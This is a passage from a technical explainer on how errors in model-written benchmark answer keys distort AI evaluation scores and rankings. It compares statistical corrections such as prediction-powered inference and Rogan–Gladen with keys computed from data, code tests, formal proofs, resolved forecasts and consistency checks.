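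The method finds many faults but misses many others. GPT-5.4 also judged about 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, which is about 550 missed faults, compared with about 710 caught. The method also needs many models, since precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models but fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items where every generative model gave the same answer, since those items can't show how answers vary with ability. They inspected by hand the 27 where that answer contradicted the key. Most of the others matched the key, and any item where the key and every model made the same mistake would be among those matches.

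A flagged label can also be right. The method flagged six questions from GPQA, whose labels Land and Bikel had assumed to be correct. Weak models seemed to guess on these questions, while strong models chose the same tempting wrong answer. Even if an expert checks every flag, correcting only flagged items would tend to raise strong models' scores most, because the method is designed to flag items that strong models miss.

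### Pooling, rescoring and blinding

Reviewing the disagreements of several systems together removes much of the bias. In the running example, the developer would send the expert every item on which A, B or C differs from the key, at most 336 items. The only key errors left would be those that all three systems repeat. C repeats 18, so the corrected key would be wrong on at most 18 items. B's measured error rate would then be between 4.1% and 5.0%, instead of the 2.3% measured when only its own disagreements are reviewed.

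If the expert made no mistakes, any errors left in the key would lower all three systems' measured error rates by the same amount, so the differences between the systems would be exactly right. C contributes most to this result because it exposes errors that A and B share with the key. It's therefore worth adding strong and varied systems to the pool even if the developer doesn't plan to rank them.

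The developer then has to rescore every system on the corrected key, but rescoring does not make up for a review that covered only one system's disagreements. If the expert had seen only B's 86 disagreements, the key would still contain the 54 errors that B repeats. B's measured error rate would be 2.3%. C's would be at least 2.8%, because C answers at least 34 of those 54 items correctly and is marked wrong on each. B, the worse system, would still rank ahead of C, even though the developer could truthfully describe the key as expert-corrected.

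The same thing can happen when a new system is tested after the review. It may correctly answer some items that all the earlier systems got wrong, and those answers will count as errors under the key. The developer should send the new system's disagreements with the corrected key to an expert too, and rescore the earlier systems after any change.

As in a random audit, the expert should not know which answer is the key's or which system gave the others. If the expert wrongly sided with the key on a quarter of C's 80 correct answers, reviewing C's disagreements would put its error rate at 2.1%. That is almost exactly right, but only because the expert's 20 mistakes happen to offset the 18 shared errors that the review missed.

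Even after a pooled and blinded review, the developer needs to check a random sample of the items on which every system matches the key. In the running example, there are at least 1,664 such items and at most 18 of them have errors, so a sample of 300 would contain, on average, at most about three errors.

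## Correcting the score with a small set of expert labels

An expert audit of 200 random items gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of each system's error rate, while the model-written key gives biased marks on the other 1,800 items. Several methods combine the two by using the expert-labelled items to estimate the errors in the key's marks. The gain in precision over the audit alone depends on how closely those marks match the system's real mistakes, and is small for a system that has become more accurate than the key.

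### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known of these methods is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Score the system against the model-written key on every item.
2. Draw a random subset and have experts answer it, as in an audit.
3. On that subset, subtract the error rate under the key from the error rate under the experts' answers. The difference estimates the key's bias for this system.
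4. Add the difference to the system's error rate under the key on the remaining items.

Let n be the number of expert-labelled items and N the number of remaining ones. For each item, y is 1 if the system is truly wrong and f is 1 if the key marks it wrong. Then

estimate = (average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items)

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the key is, because the two averages of the key's marks, f, cancel in expectation and leave the average of the experts' verdicts, y. The developer doesn't need to know why the key errs. But the estimate can still be very noisy, because y − f is non-zero on every item with a wrong mark. If wrong marks are more common than the system's mistakes, the correction varies more than a plain average of the experts' verdicts.

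*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, on the key's marks:

estimate = (average of y over the n items) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the key. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The weight that minimises the variance is

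λ* = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

and the variance is then

Var(y)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between y and f. The first factor is the variance from the expert labels alone, so with the best weight the key can't do harm. In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the same few labels, so this guarantee holds only approximately in small samples.

### System C with 200 expert labels

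Suppose the 200 items contain 4 of C's 40 true errors and 10 of the 102 answers that the key marks wrong. On these items, C's error rate is 5.0% under the key and 2.0% under the experts' answers, a difference of three points. On the other 1,800 items, its error rate under the key is 5.1%. The unweighted method subtracts the three points from that 5.1% and gives 2.1%, close to the true 2%.

Another sample might also contain 4 true errors but only 7 answers marked wrong. The unweighted estimate would then be 3.8%, because the sample happened to include few of the key's errors and the method would underestimate the bias. With the best weight for C, 0.19, the estimate would be 2.3%.

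The table gives the standard errors for all three systems, treating the 2,000 items as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Squared correlation, ρ² | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.105 |
| Best weight, λ* | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Standard error, experts alone (points) | 2.12 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Standard error, unweighted correction | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
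| Standard error, best weight | 1.55 | 1.38 | 0.94 |
| Expert labels the 200 are worth | 376 | 250 | 221 |

The unweighted correction has almost the same standard error for all three systems, because that error depends mainly on the share of wrong marks, which is between 4.6% and 4.9%. For A, whose own error rate is twice that share, the correction is more precise than using the expert labels alone. For C, it is much less precise. Even the best weighting only reduces C's standard error from 0.99 points with the expert labels alone to 0.94, the same reduction as having the experts label 21 more items.

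The last row uses a formula from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/total items)].

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers model labels not worth using below 0.2. A meets the 0.4 threshold, B is just above 0.2, and C is well below 0.2. The correction therefore helps most with A, which the key already ranks correctly.

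For C, the key is more useful for choosing which items experts check than for supplementing a random sample of expert labels. Having experts check all 102 of C's disagreements with the key and 300 of the agreements estimated C's score about as precisely as 580 random checks would. Checking 402 randomly chosen items and combining the expert labels with the key's marks would be as precise as about 440 random checks.

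### Why the gain is at most a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much the AI-written key can help. If agreement, the share of a system's marks that are right, is at least one half and no higher than the tested system's accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half. The variance can't fall below (1 − ρ²) times its value with expert labels alone, so the key at most doubles the effective number of expert labels, however many model-labelled items are added.

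For right-or-wrong scores, the same paper proves that no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted one if it uses only the marks and the expert labels and doesn't model the content of the questions.

The factor of two comes from the best case. Suppose a system makes 20 errors on 2,000 items, and the key marks all 20 wrong along with 20 correct answers. The system's accuracy and the key's agreement with the expert labels are both 99%. An answer marked correct is always correct, but an answer marked wrong is equally likely to be right or wrong. The squared correlation between the key's marks and the expert labels is 0.495, and the gain is just under a factor of two. The gain would be smaller if some of the key's 20 mistakes were real errors that it marked correct.

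C is far from this best case. Only 22 of its 102 answers marked wrong are actually wrong, and another 18 wrong answers were marked correct. C's gain could not exceed 12% even with an unlimited supply of model-labelled items.

The limit is much lower when the questions are yes/no and the system is right wherever the key is right, which is the case that fully reverses a ranking. Every answer marked wrong is then correct. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain is at most a factor of 1.125, and that it reaches this maximum only when the key is right half the time. With a 95% accurate key, ρ² is at most 0.0007, so the model's labels are almost useless for this purpose.

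High agreement between the marks and the expert labels doesn't guarantee any gain. If a system is wrong on 2% of items and the marks flag a random 2% as wrong, the agreement is 96% and the measured error rate is right on average. But the marks carry no information about which answers are wrong, so their correlation with the expert labels is zero. The developer doesn't know that the bias is zero and still has to estimate it from the expert labels.

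### Gains measured on real benchmarks

The researchers calculated the best possible gain for several pairs of models. On MMLU, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama-3 70B as the key. The gain stayed below two, often far below, except when a leading model wrote the key for Llama-2 7B, a much weaker system. It stayed below two even in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 writing the key for Llama-3 70B.

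They also found no gain above two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing the better of two chatbot replies, though some gains came close. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain was below two even when the strongest model wrote the key used to score the weakest.

A model can also supply a probability instead of a single answer. The researchers scored each answer by the probability that Llama-3.1 405B gave it, so that a doubtful key entry counted for less. This always increased the gain, but the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the larger Llama.

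A newer labelling model would probably show higher agreement on the same questions, but the tested systems have improved too, and the theorem depends on how the two compare. Even a fairly recent model is a weak substitute for people when choosing between chatbot replies. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's choices matched human ones 68.34% of the time. If there were no ties, both sides won equally often and the errors were symmetric, the squared correlation between the model's choices and the human ones would be about 0.13, and the gain would be at most 16%.

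### Where the limit does not apply

The theorem assumes that the tested system is at least as accurate as the marks, so the correction can help more with weaker systems. The limit rises from two to four if the marks contain half as many errors as the system makes, and to 20 if they contain a tenth as many. Models that companies use to save money are therefore still good candidates for this correction.

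Dorner and colleagues also exempt tasks where grading is much easier than answering, and tasks with enough data to train a specialised grader. Neither exemption helps much with a model-written key, because the labelling model had to answer the questions itself.

Another way around the limit is to sample some groups of items more heavily than others. A labelling model that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, and the gain in those subjects can exceed two. The researchers checked this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 wrote the key for two stronger models, the gain did not exceed two in any subject. It did in six subjects when the stronger Claude wrote the key for GPT-4. Grouping by subject is therefore unlikely to help much with frontier models, but a better choice of groups can, as in the design that reviewed all of C's disagreements.

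The limit applies to unbiased methods. A developer who knew exactly how often the key mismarks C's right and wrong answers would not need expert labels to learn the bias, and 200 expert labels would then be worth about 390. Developers may therefore be tempted to borrow these rates from elsewhere.

### Correcting by true-positive and true-negative rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, base their correction on these rates. The true-positive rate, q₁, is the share of correct answers that receive a correct mark. The true-negative rate, q₀, is the share of wrong answers marked wrong. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the share of its answers marked correct is

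p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula also shows when a raw score is too high or too low. If q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, for example, the raw score overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above it.

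Suppose the developer has measured both rates on system A. The key marks 1,780 of A's 1,800 correct answers correct and 128 of A's 200 wrong answers wrong, so q₁ is 0.989 and q₀ is 0.64. The key marks 94.9% of C's answers correct. Applying A's rates to C gives (0.949 + 0.64 − 1)/(0.64 + 0.989 − 1), or about 93.7%. C's true accuracy is 98%, so the correction moves the score further from the true value.

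With C's own rates, 0.959 and 0.55, the formula returns exactly 98%. The true-positive rate is lower for C because C correctly answers 80 items that the key gets wrong, while A correctly answers only 20 of them. The rates depend on both the key and the system being tested, so a developer can't measure them once and reuse them for other systems.

Using the same q₀ and q₁ for every system also can't correct a ranking, because the formula then shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way and keeps their order. With A's rates, B's corrected score is 94.9%, close to its true 95%, but B still ranks above C. The false gap between them grows from 0.8 to 1.3 points because the formula divides it by q₀ + q₁ − 1.

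*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to MMLU-Pro questions. The statistic J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 summarizes how well a grader marks. It is 1 for perfect marks and 0 for marks unrelated to the truth.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
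|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers, and the 95% intervals for the difference in J exclude zero. Using the same rates for both systems produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system before trusting a correction. An estimated difference near zero doesn't justify sharing rates, because small samples can miss a real difference.

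Lee and colleagues state that reusing rates requires the marks to depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under that condition, their method, unlike prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased even if the expert-labelled items contain a different mix of right and wrong answers from the benchmark. A model-written key breaks the condition whenever systems differ in how they do on the items the key gets wrong.

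Measuring the rates separately for each system need not take extra expert time. Once experts have written the correct answers to 200 items, the developer can score every system on them and calculate its rates, though an expert may still need to judge each free-text answer. The estimate of q₀ for C would be imprecise, however, because a random sample of 200 items would contain only about four of C's wrong answers. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives C's corrected score a standard error of about 3.1 points, three times that of a score estimated from the expert labels alone.

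### Limiting the rates to a plausible range

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, published a method in April 2026 that estimates the error rate and the key's two rates together. In the notation used here, an expert-labelled item falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- wrong and marked wrong: e × q₀
- wrong but marked correct: e × (1 − q₀)
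- right but marked wrong: (1 − e) × (1 − q₁)
- right and marked correct: (1 − e) × q₁

Here e is the system's true error rate. For an item without an expert label, the developer sees only the mark, and the probability that it is marked wrong is the sum of the first and third lines. The method multiplies the probabilities of everything observed and finds the values of e, q₀ and q₁ that make the product largest. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, except that Shen and colleagues constrain each rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the expert-labelled items.

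A typical sample of C's answers has two of four wrong answers and eight of 196 correct answers marked wrong. For such a sample, q₀ would have to lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the share of correct answers marked wrong between about 3% and 6%. More expert labels would narrow both ranges.

The constraints reduce the variance but introduce some bias if a true rate lies outside its range. For a system that is rarely wrong, the second range, for the share of correct answers marked wrong, matters far more. At C's 2% error rate, there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so a one-point mistake in that share biases the estimate 49 times as much as a one-point mistake in q₀.

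The method also assumes that both sets of items are independent random samples of the same system's answers, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that each rate is the same across all items. A second version relaxes the last assumption by grouping items by the grader's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of chatbot replies labelled for safety, the basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the strongest ungrouped alternatives. The grouped version reduced it by up to about 30% when expert labels were scarce. These gains are useful but modest, since adding about 10% more labels would also reduce the error by 9%. In the main tests, the grader was a much larger model than the system it graded, whereas the author of an overtaken key is no stronger than the systems being tested.

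The simulations of rare errors are less encouraging. In one, the true failure rate was 2%, and the grader flagged 70% of the failures and 30% of the good answers. With 100 expert labels, the method's mean squared error was 0.00233, a typical error of 4.8 points. Averaging 100 expert labels alone would have a typical error of 1.4 points. With a nearly perfect grader, the method was slightly more accurate than averaging at a 2% failure rate but far less accurate at 1%. The paper acknowledges that the rates can be hard to identify when the expert labels include very few failures. At a 2% failure rate, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. For a system like C, using the expert labels alone is safer.

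### What to report with a corrected score

A reader needs to know the raw score, the corrected score with its confidence interval, the number of expert-labelled items, and how the developer chose them. For C, a report might give a measured error rate of 5.1% against the model-written key and a corrected rate of 2.0%, based on expert labels for 200 randomly chosen items.

When errors are rare, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can give a misleading interval. For C it gives 0.2% to 3.8%, and the upper end is too low. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score in small samples, and warns against bootstrap intervals, which were usually too narrow. If we treat the sample as 221 effective labels, the Wilson interval is about 0.8% to 4.8% for C and 2.9% to 8.4% for B. The corrected estimates correctly put C ahead of B, but the intervals overlap, so a report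 shouldn't present the order as settled.

To compare two systems directly, the developer should use the same expert-labelled items for both and report an interval for the difference. Dorner and colleagues point out that the best weights for estimating the difference are not the best weights for estimating each score separately. Choosing new weights for every pair can produce comparisons that don't fit into one ranking, so a leaderboard needs a single corrected score per system.

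Arawjo also asks for the exact model version and prompt behind the model's labels, the agreement between experts, the squared correlation for each system and the effective number of labels. The expert-labelled items should not be used to improve the labelling model's prompt, because the model would then look more accurate on those items than on the rest. The suggested minimum is 30 expert labels per system, but that is far too few for a system like C, which would make no errors on 30 random items about 55% of the time.

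The correction is needed even when the grader's agreement with human labels is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes/no grader reached a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, which researchers often describe as almost perfect. Tests on its uncorrected marks still found a difference where none existed about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If agreement is complete on a small sample, the correction treats the model's labels as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system, one wrongly marked yes and one wrongly marked no, and disclosing them in the report.

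## Answer keys that do not depend on a model's ability to answer

Expert audits, votes and reviews all need someone or something that can answer the question. For some tasks, a developer can instead compute the answer from data, run code against tests, check a formal proof, build the question around a known answer, or wait for an event to settle it. The key's accuracy then doesn't depend on how good any model is at the task, so better systems don't make the key obsolete. These keys still contain mistakes, which come from bad records, weak tests and misstated problems.

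### Computing the answer from data

*Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) takes its solar-cell answer key from a database of measured devices. Templates turned combinations of materials and periods into 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency is for cells with a certain layer, and a program computed the answers from the records. A median question needs at least 15 devices from five papers, and a comparison needs a gap of at least half a percentage point, so a few bad records are unlikely to change an answer.

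No model had to work out an answer, but a model did supply some of the data. People had curated the 40,889 records from papers up to 2021. Claude helped extract the 4,552 later records, and 384 of the 755 questions depend on them. Han and colleagues kept an extracted record only if its voltage, current and fill factor multiplied to within 5% of the stated efficiency. This catches a misread number, but not a correct set of numbers filed under the wrong material. In a follow-up study, the team also found 13 human-curated records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 answers depended on these records.

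Errors in the records are usually unrelated to how difficult a question is for a system, so they should act like random key errors, which lower scores without reordering the systems. But the best system in the study could query the database that produced the key, so where a record is wrong, it can repeat the mistake and get credit, while a system that reads the original paper correctly loses a point. This probably explains little of its 33-point lead over text retrieval, because text retrieval got every list, maximum and count question wrong. The lead was also slightly larger on questions that use the human-curated records.

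### Running code against tests

In SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, each task comes from a real repair to an open-source project. The evaluator applies a system's proposed patch to the old code, then runs the project's existing tests and the tests its programmers added with their own fix. The patch succeeds if it passes all of these tests. Any working solution can pass, even one that nobody has thought of before.

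*SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that a correct patch must pass these tests, but a patch that passes may still be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests check the output of a function that escapes special characters in text, but they never run the code that processes web addresses, which the repair also affects. A patch that fixes the function but neglects the address code therefore passes.

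*SWE-ABS* strengthens the tests by first generating new ones for code that the patch affects but the old tests never run. It then creates plausible wrong patches that the tests still accept, and adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about one in five.

Some of those 2,184 patches may be correct, because a new test can demand something that only the reference patch does. Before the main evaluation, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53, which they revised or removed. Human programmers also write overly narrow tests, as OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified showed. Tests that check too little inflate scores, and overly narrow tests lower them by rejecting correct solutions, so a benchmark with both faults can have a plausible average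 score despite many wrong verdicts.

A better way to judge a set of tests is to run it on several patches already known to be right or wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this, but it uses a language model to remove tasks whose original tests are weak or tied to one implementation, so the benchmark still depends on a model's ability to detect bad tests.

### Checking formal proofs

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors. Each unsolved problem has a placeholder for the proof. A system replaces the placeholder with an attempted proof, which the kernel accepts or rejects. If the problem asks for a number, the system must supply it and prove that it is right.

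This collection of formal statements is the closest thing to an answer key that works however capable the tested systems become. It needs no reference answers, and 1,642 of its statements were open conjectures at the time of the paper's count. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection.

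However, the kernel checks only the formal statement, which may not match what its writer meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives many examples. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without warning. One exercise leaves out the theorem's requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional. A problem in another benchmark had two contradictory assumptions, which made it trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

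Automatic checks of 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, certified 398 faults, such as theorems with counterexamples. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so these figures don't give an error rate. Even a perfect system loses a point on a false statement, because it can't be proved. If a problem's assumptions contradict each other, any system that notices can prove the statement and gain a point. A bug in older versions of the proof checker Lean also made it accept at least three invalid proofs from one AI prover, so the checking software needs to be up to date.

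*Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 misstated problems so far. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand but now mostly use AI tools, so a model can misread a problem and formalise the wrong one. A human expert reviews every statement before it enters the collection. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an automated prover, also regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, and its successes mainly expose mistakes in the wording. Strong systems help find these mistakes, but a misstated problem that is about as hard as the intended one could go unnoticed for a long time.

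### Building the question from a known answer

Some questions are much easier to write than to answer. A developer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, even if the developer could not have found them from the product alone. The same idea works for tests of graders, which need answers that the developer already knows to be right or wrong.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, collected several answers to each question from each of nine models and marked them against a known final answer. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. A grader has to pick the right answer in each pair, which is already known from the marking. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, had earlier made 350 such pairs from GPT-4o's answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

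These keys contain any mistakes that were in the source. JudgeBench took 154 of its pairs from MMLU-Pro, which has some wrong labels, and a wrong label can reverse the verdict on a pair. The model that writes the answers also affects the difficulty, because a question can produce a pair only if that model sometimes gets it wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer in 64% of the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but in only 45% of those made from its own. A benchmark can therefore give a misleading comparison between the model that wrote the answers and other models, even if all its verdicts are correct.

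### Waiting for an event to settle the answer

No labeller could have written the answer key in advance for the forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, on which three models made such similar errors. In such tests, the developer writes a question with a deadline and names the source that will be used to determine the answer. Each system gives a probability before the deadline. Afterwards, the developer computes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

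The main drawback is waiting for the events to happen. Using past events avoids the wait, but a system may have seen the outcomes in its training data. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) notes that even with future events, a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one if its training data ends earlier.

Ambiguous wording can make the answer key depend on a model again. If a model writes the question "Will the company release its new chip by June?" and the company releases it to only a few customers, the answer may be unclear. Somebody then has to decide what the question meant, and if a model decides, the key contains that model's mistakes. People should check the wording and the settlement rule before any system makes a forecast.

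### Graders with and without a good reference

Free-text answers need a grader even when the key is sound. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, the November 2026 photovoltaics study, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a grader with and without the key. With the key, it agreed with 99.4% of the computed verdicts (a kappa of 0.982) and ranked all six systems correctly. Without the key, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system with database access and put that system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%.

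When the same grader could also see the retrieved passages and the system's database queries, it estimated the accuracy at 52.2%, which is almost exactly right. But it had accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones, and these errors cancelled out. A weak grader can also make mistakes with a sound key. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, accepted 10.3% of wrong answers even when it had the key.

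Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether graders fail on questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench. Experts judged 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models also graded the answers, using no reference, their own answer as a reference, or a human-written reference. The table shows how well two of the graders agreed with the experts, measured by kappa.

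| Grader | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answered wrongly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o graded poorly on questions it had answered wrongly. With a human reference, its agreement with the experts on those questions was the highest in the table, so the questions weren't inherently harder to grade. Qwen, a far smaller model, agreed with the experts better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one. The figures for questions a grader got wrong have margins of about 0.1, but these gaps are much larger.

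A slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, but only 0.21 with a human reference the researchers had edited to be wrong. Graders can easily ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one leads them to reject correct answers. This matters for model-written keys, because 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references written by GPT-4 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Human-verified references from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Checking a model's references may therefore be enough, although Krumdick and colleagues warn that a model's own references can increase its bias towards its own answers.

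JudgeBench also found that grading is often about as hard as answering. GPT-4o solved 55% of the underlying questions and picked the right answer in 57% of the pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and 64%. (The grader saw each pair in both orders, and its pick counted as correct if it chose the right answer at least once and never chose the wrong one.) The two rates differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it. A developer therefore has to show for each task that answers are easy to verify.

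Graders can also become less accurate as the systems they grade improve. Singh and colleagues trained nine graders, using three models and three training methods, on answers from older systems that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems. All nine were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, when tested on answers from newer systems that solved 42–50%. Retraining on the newer systems' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered accuracy on the older ones by at most 3.3 points.

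New questions often reduced the graders' accuracy more than new systems did. The graders were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training. A developer who updates both the questions and the list of tested systems should expect both losses. Retraining also requires answers with known verdicts, so it is easiest on tasks that already have a trustworthy key.

### Counting contradictions in a system's own answers

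A developer without an answer key can still check whether a system's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method. The tester chooses questions whose true answers must satisfy a rule, asks the system all of them, and counts how often its answers break the rule. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one. This check needs only one system, whereas the contradiction bound needs two.

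They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who should win, but doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it had recommended. These inconsistencies show that some of Leela's evaluations were wrong, without a chess expert having to work out the correct ones.

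Language models contradicted themselves far more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they missed that total by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a defendant but approved it when the researchers gave the same person a worse criminal record. These models are old, but the same checks can be run on newer ones.

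As with two models, contradictions give only a lower limit on the error rate. If a system answers yes/no questions and their negations, each contradiction contains exactly one mistake, so contradictions on 4% of pairs mean that at least 2% of the answers are wrong. A system with C's true error rate of 2% could contradict itself on as many as 4% of pairs, or on none if it made every mistake in both versions of the question.

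Consistency checks miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on negations, paraphrases or conditional probabilities, but its forecasts are useless. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling, although a search that evolved difficult chess positions found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies. The questions can also be faulty. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write paraphrases and checked them by hand, but acknowledge that some may still describe a slightly different event.

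*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency could therefore help rank forecasters before the outcomes are known, but the relationship may not hold if developers try to improve consistency directly. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

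### Tasks with no such key

None of these keys is available when quality is a matter of judgement. No database, test, proof or future event can settle whether a literature review is insightful, an essay is well written, a research proposal is promising or code is easy to maintain. Many safety labels, such as whether a reply is harmful, have the same problem because they depend on a policy that people have to interpret.

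Graders can be badly wrong on such work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the grading model rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490, on a scale based on pairwise comparisons. The grading model did better at judging whether a review covered the expected papers, which is closer to checking an answer against a key.

References and scoring guides can help graders agree with people, but they don't make the answer objective. In *RAVEL* (2026), a grader's preferences between pieces of writing matched people's 92% of the time with a high-quality reference text and 56% without one. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed scoring guide raised the correlation between model and expert grades on long financial tasks from 0.20 to 0.62, but the grader still consistently scored the models' work too highly. Developers can use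 a computed key to score the checkable parts of such tasks, like the arithmetic in a financial model or the existence of a cited paper, but experts still have to judge the rest.
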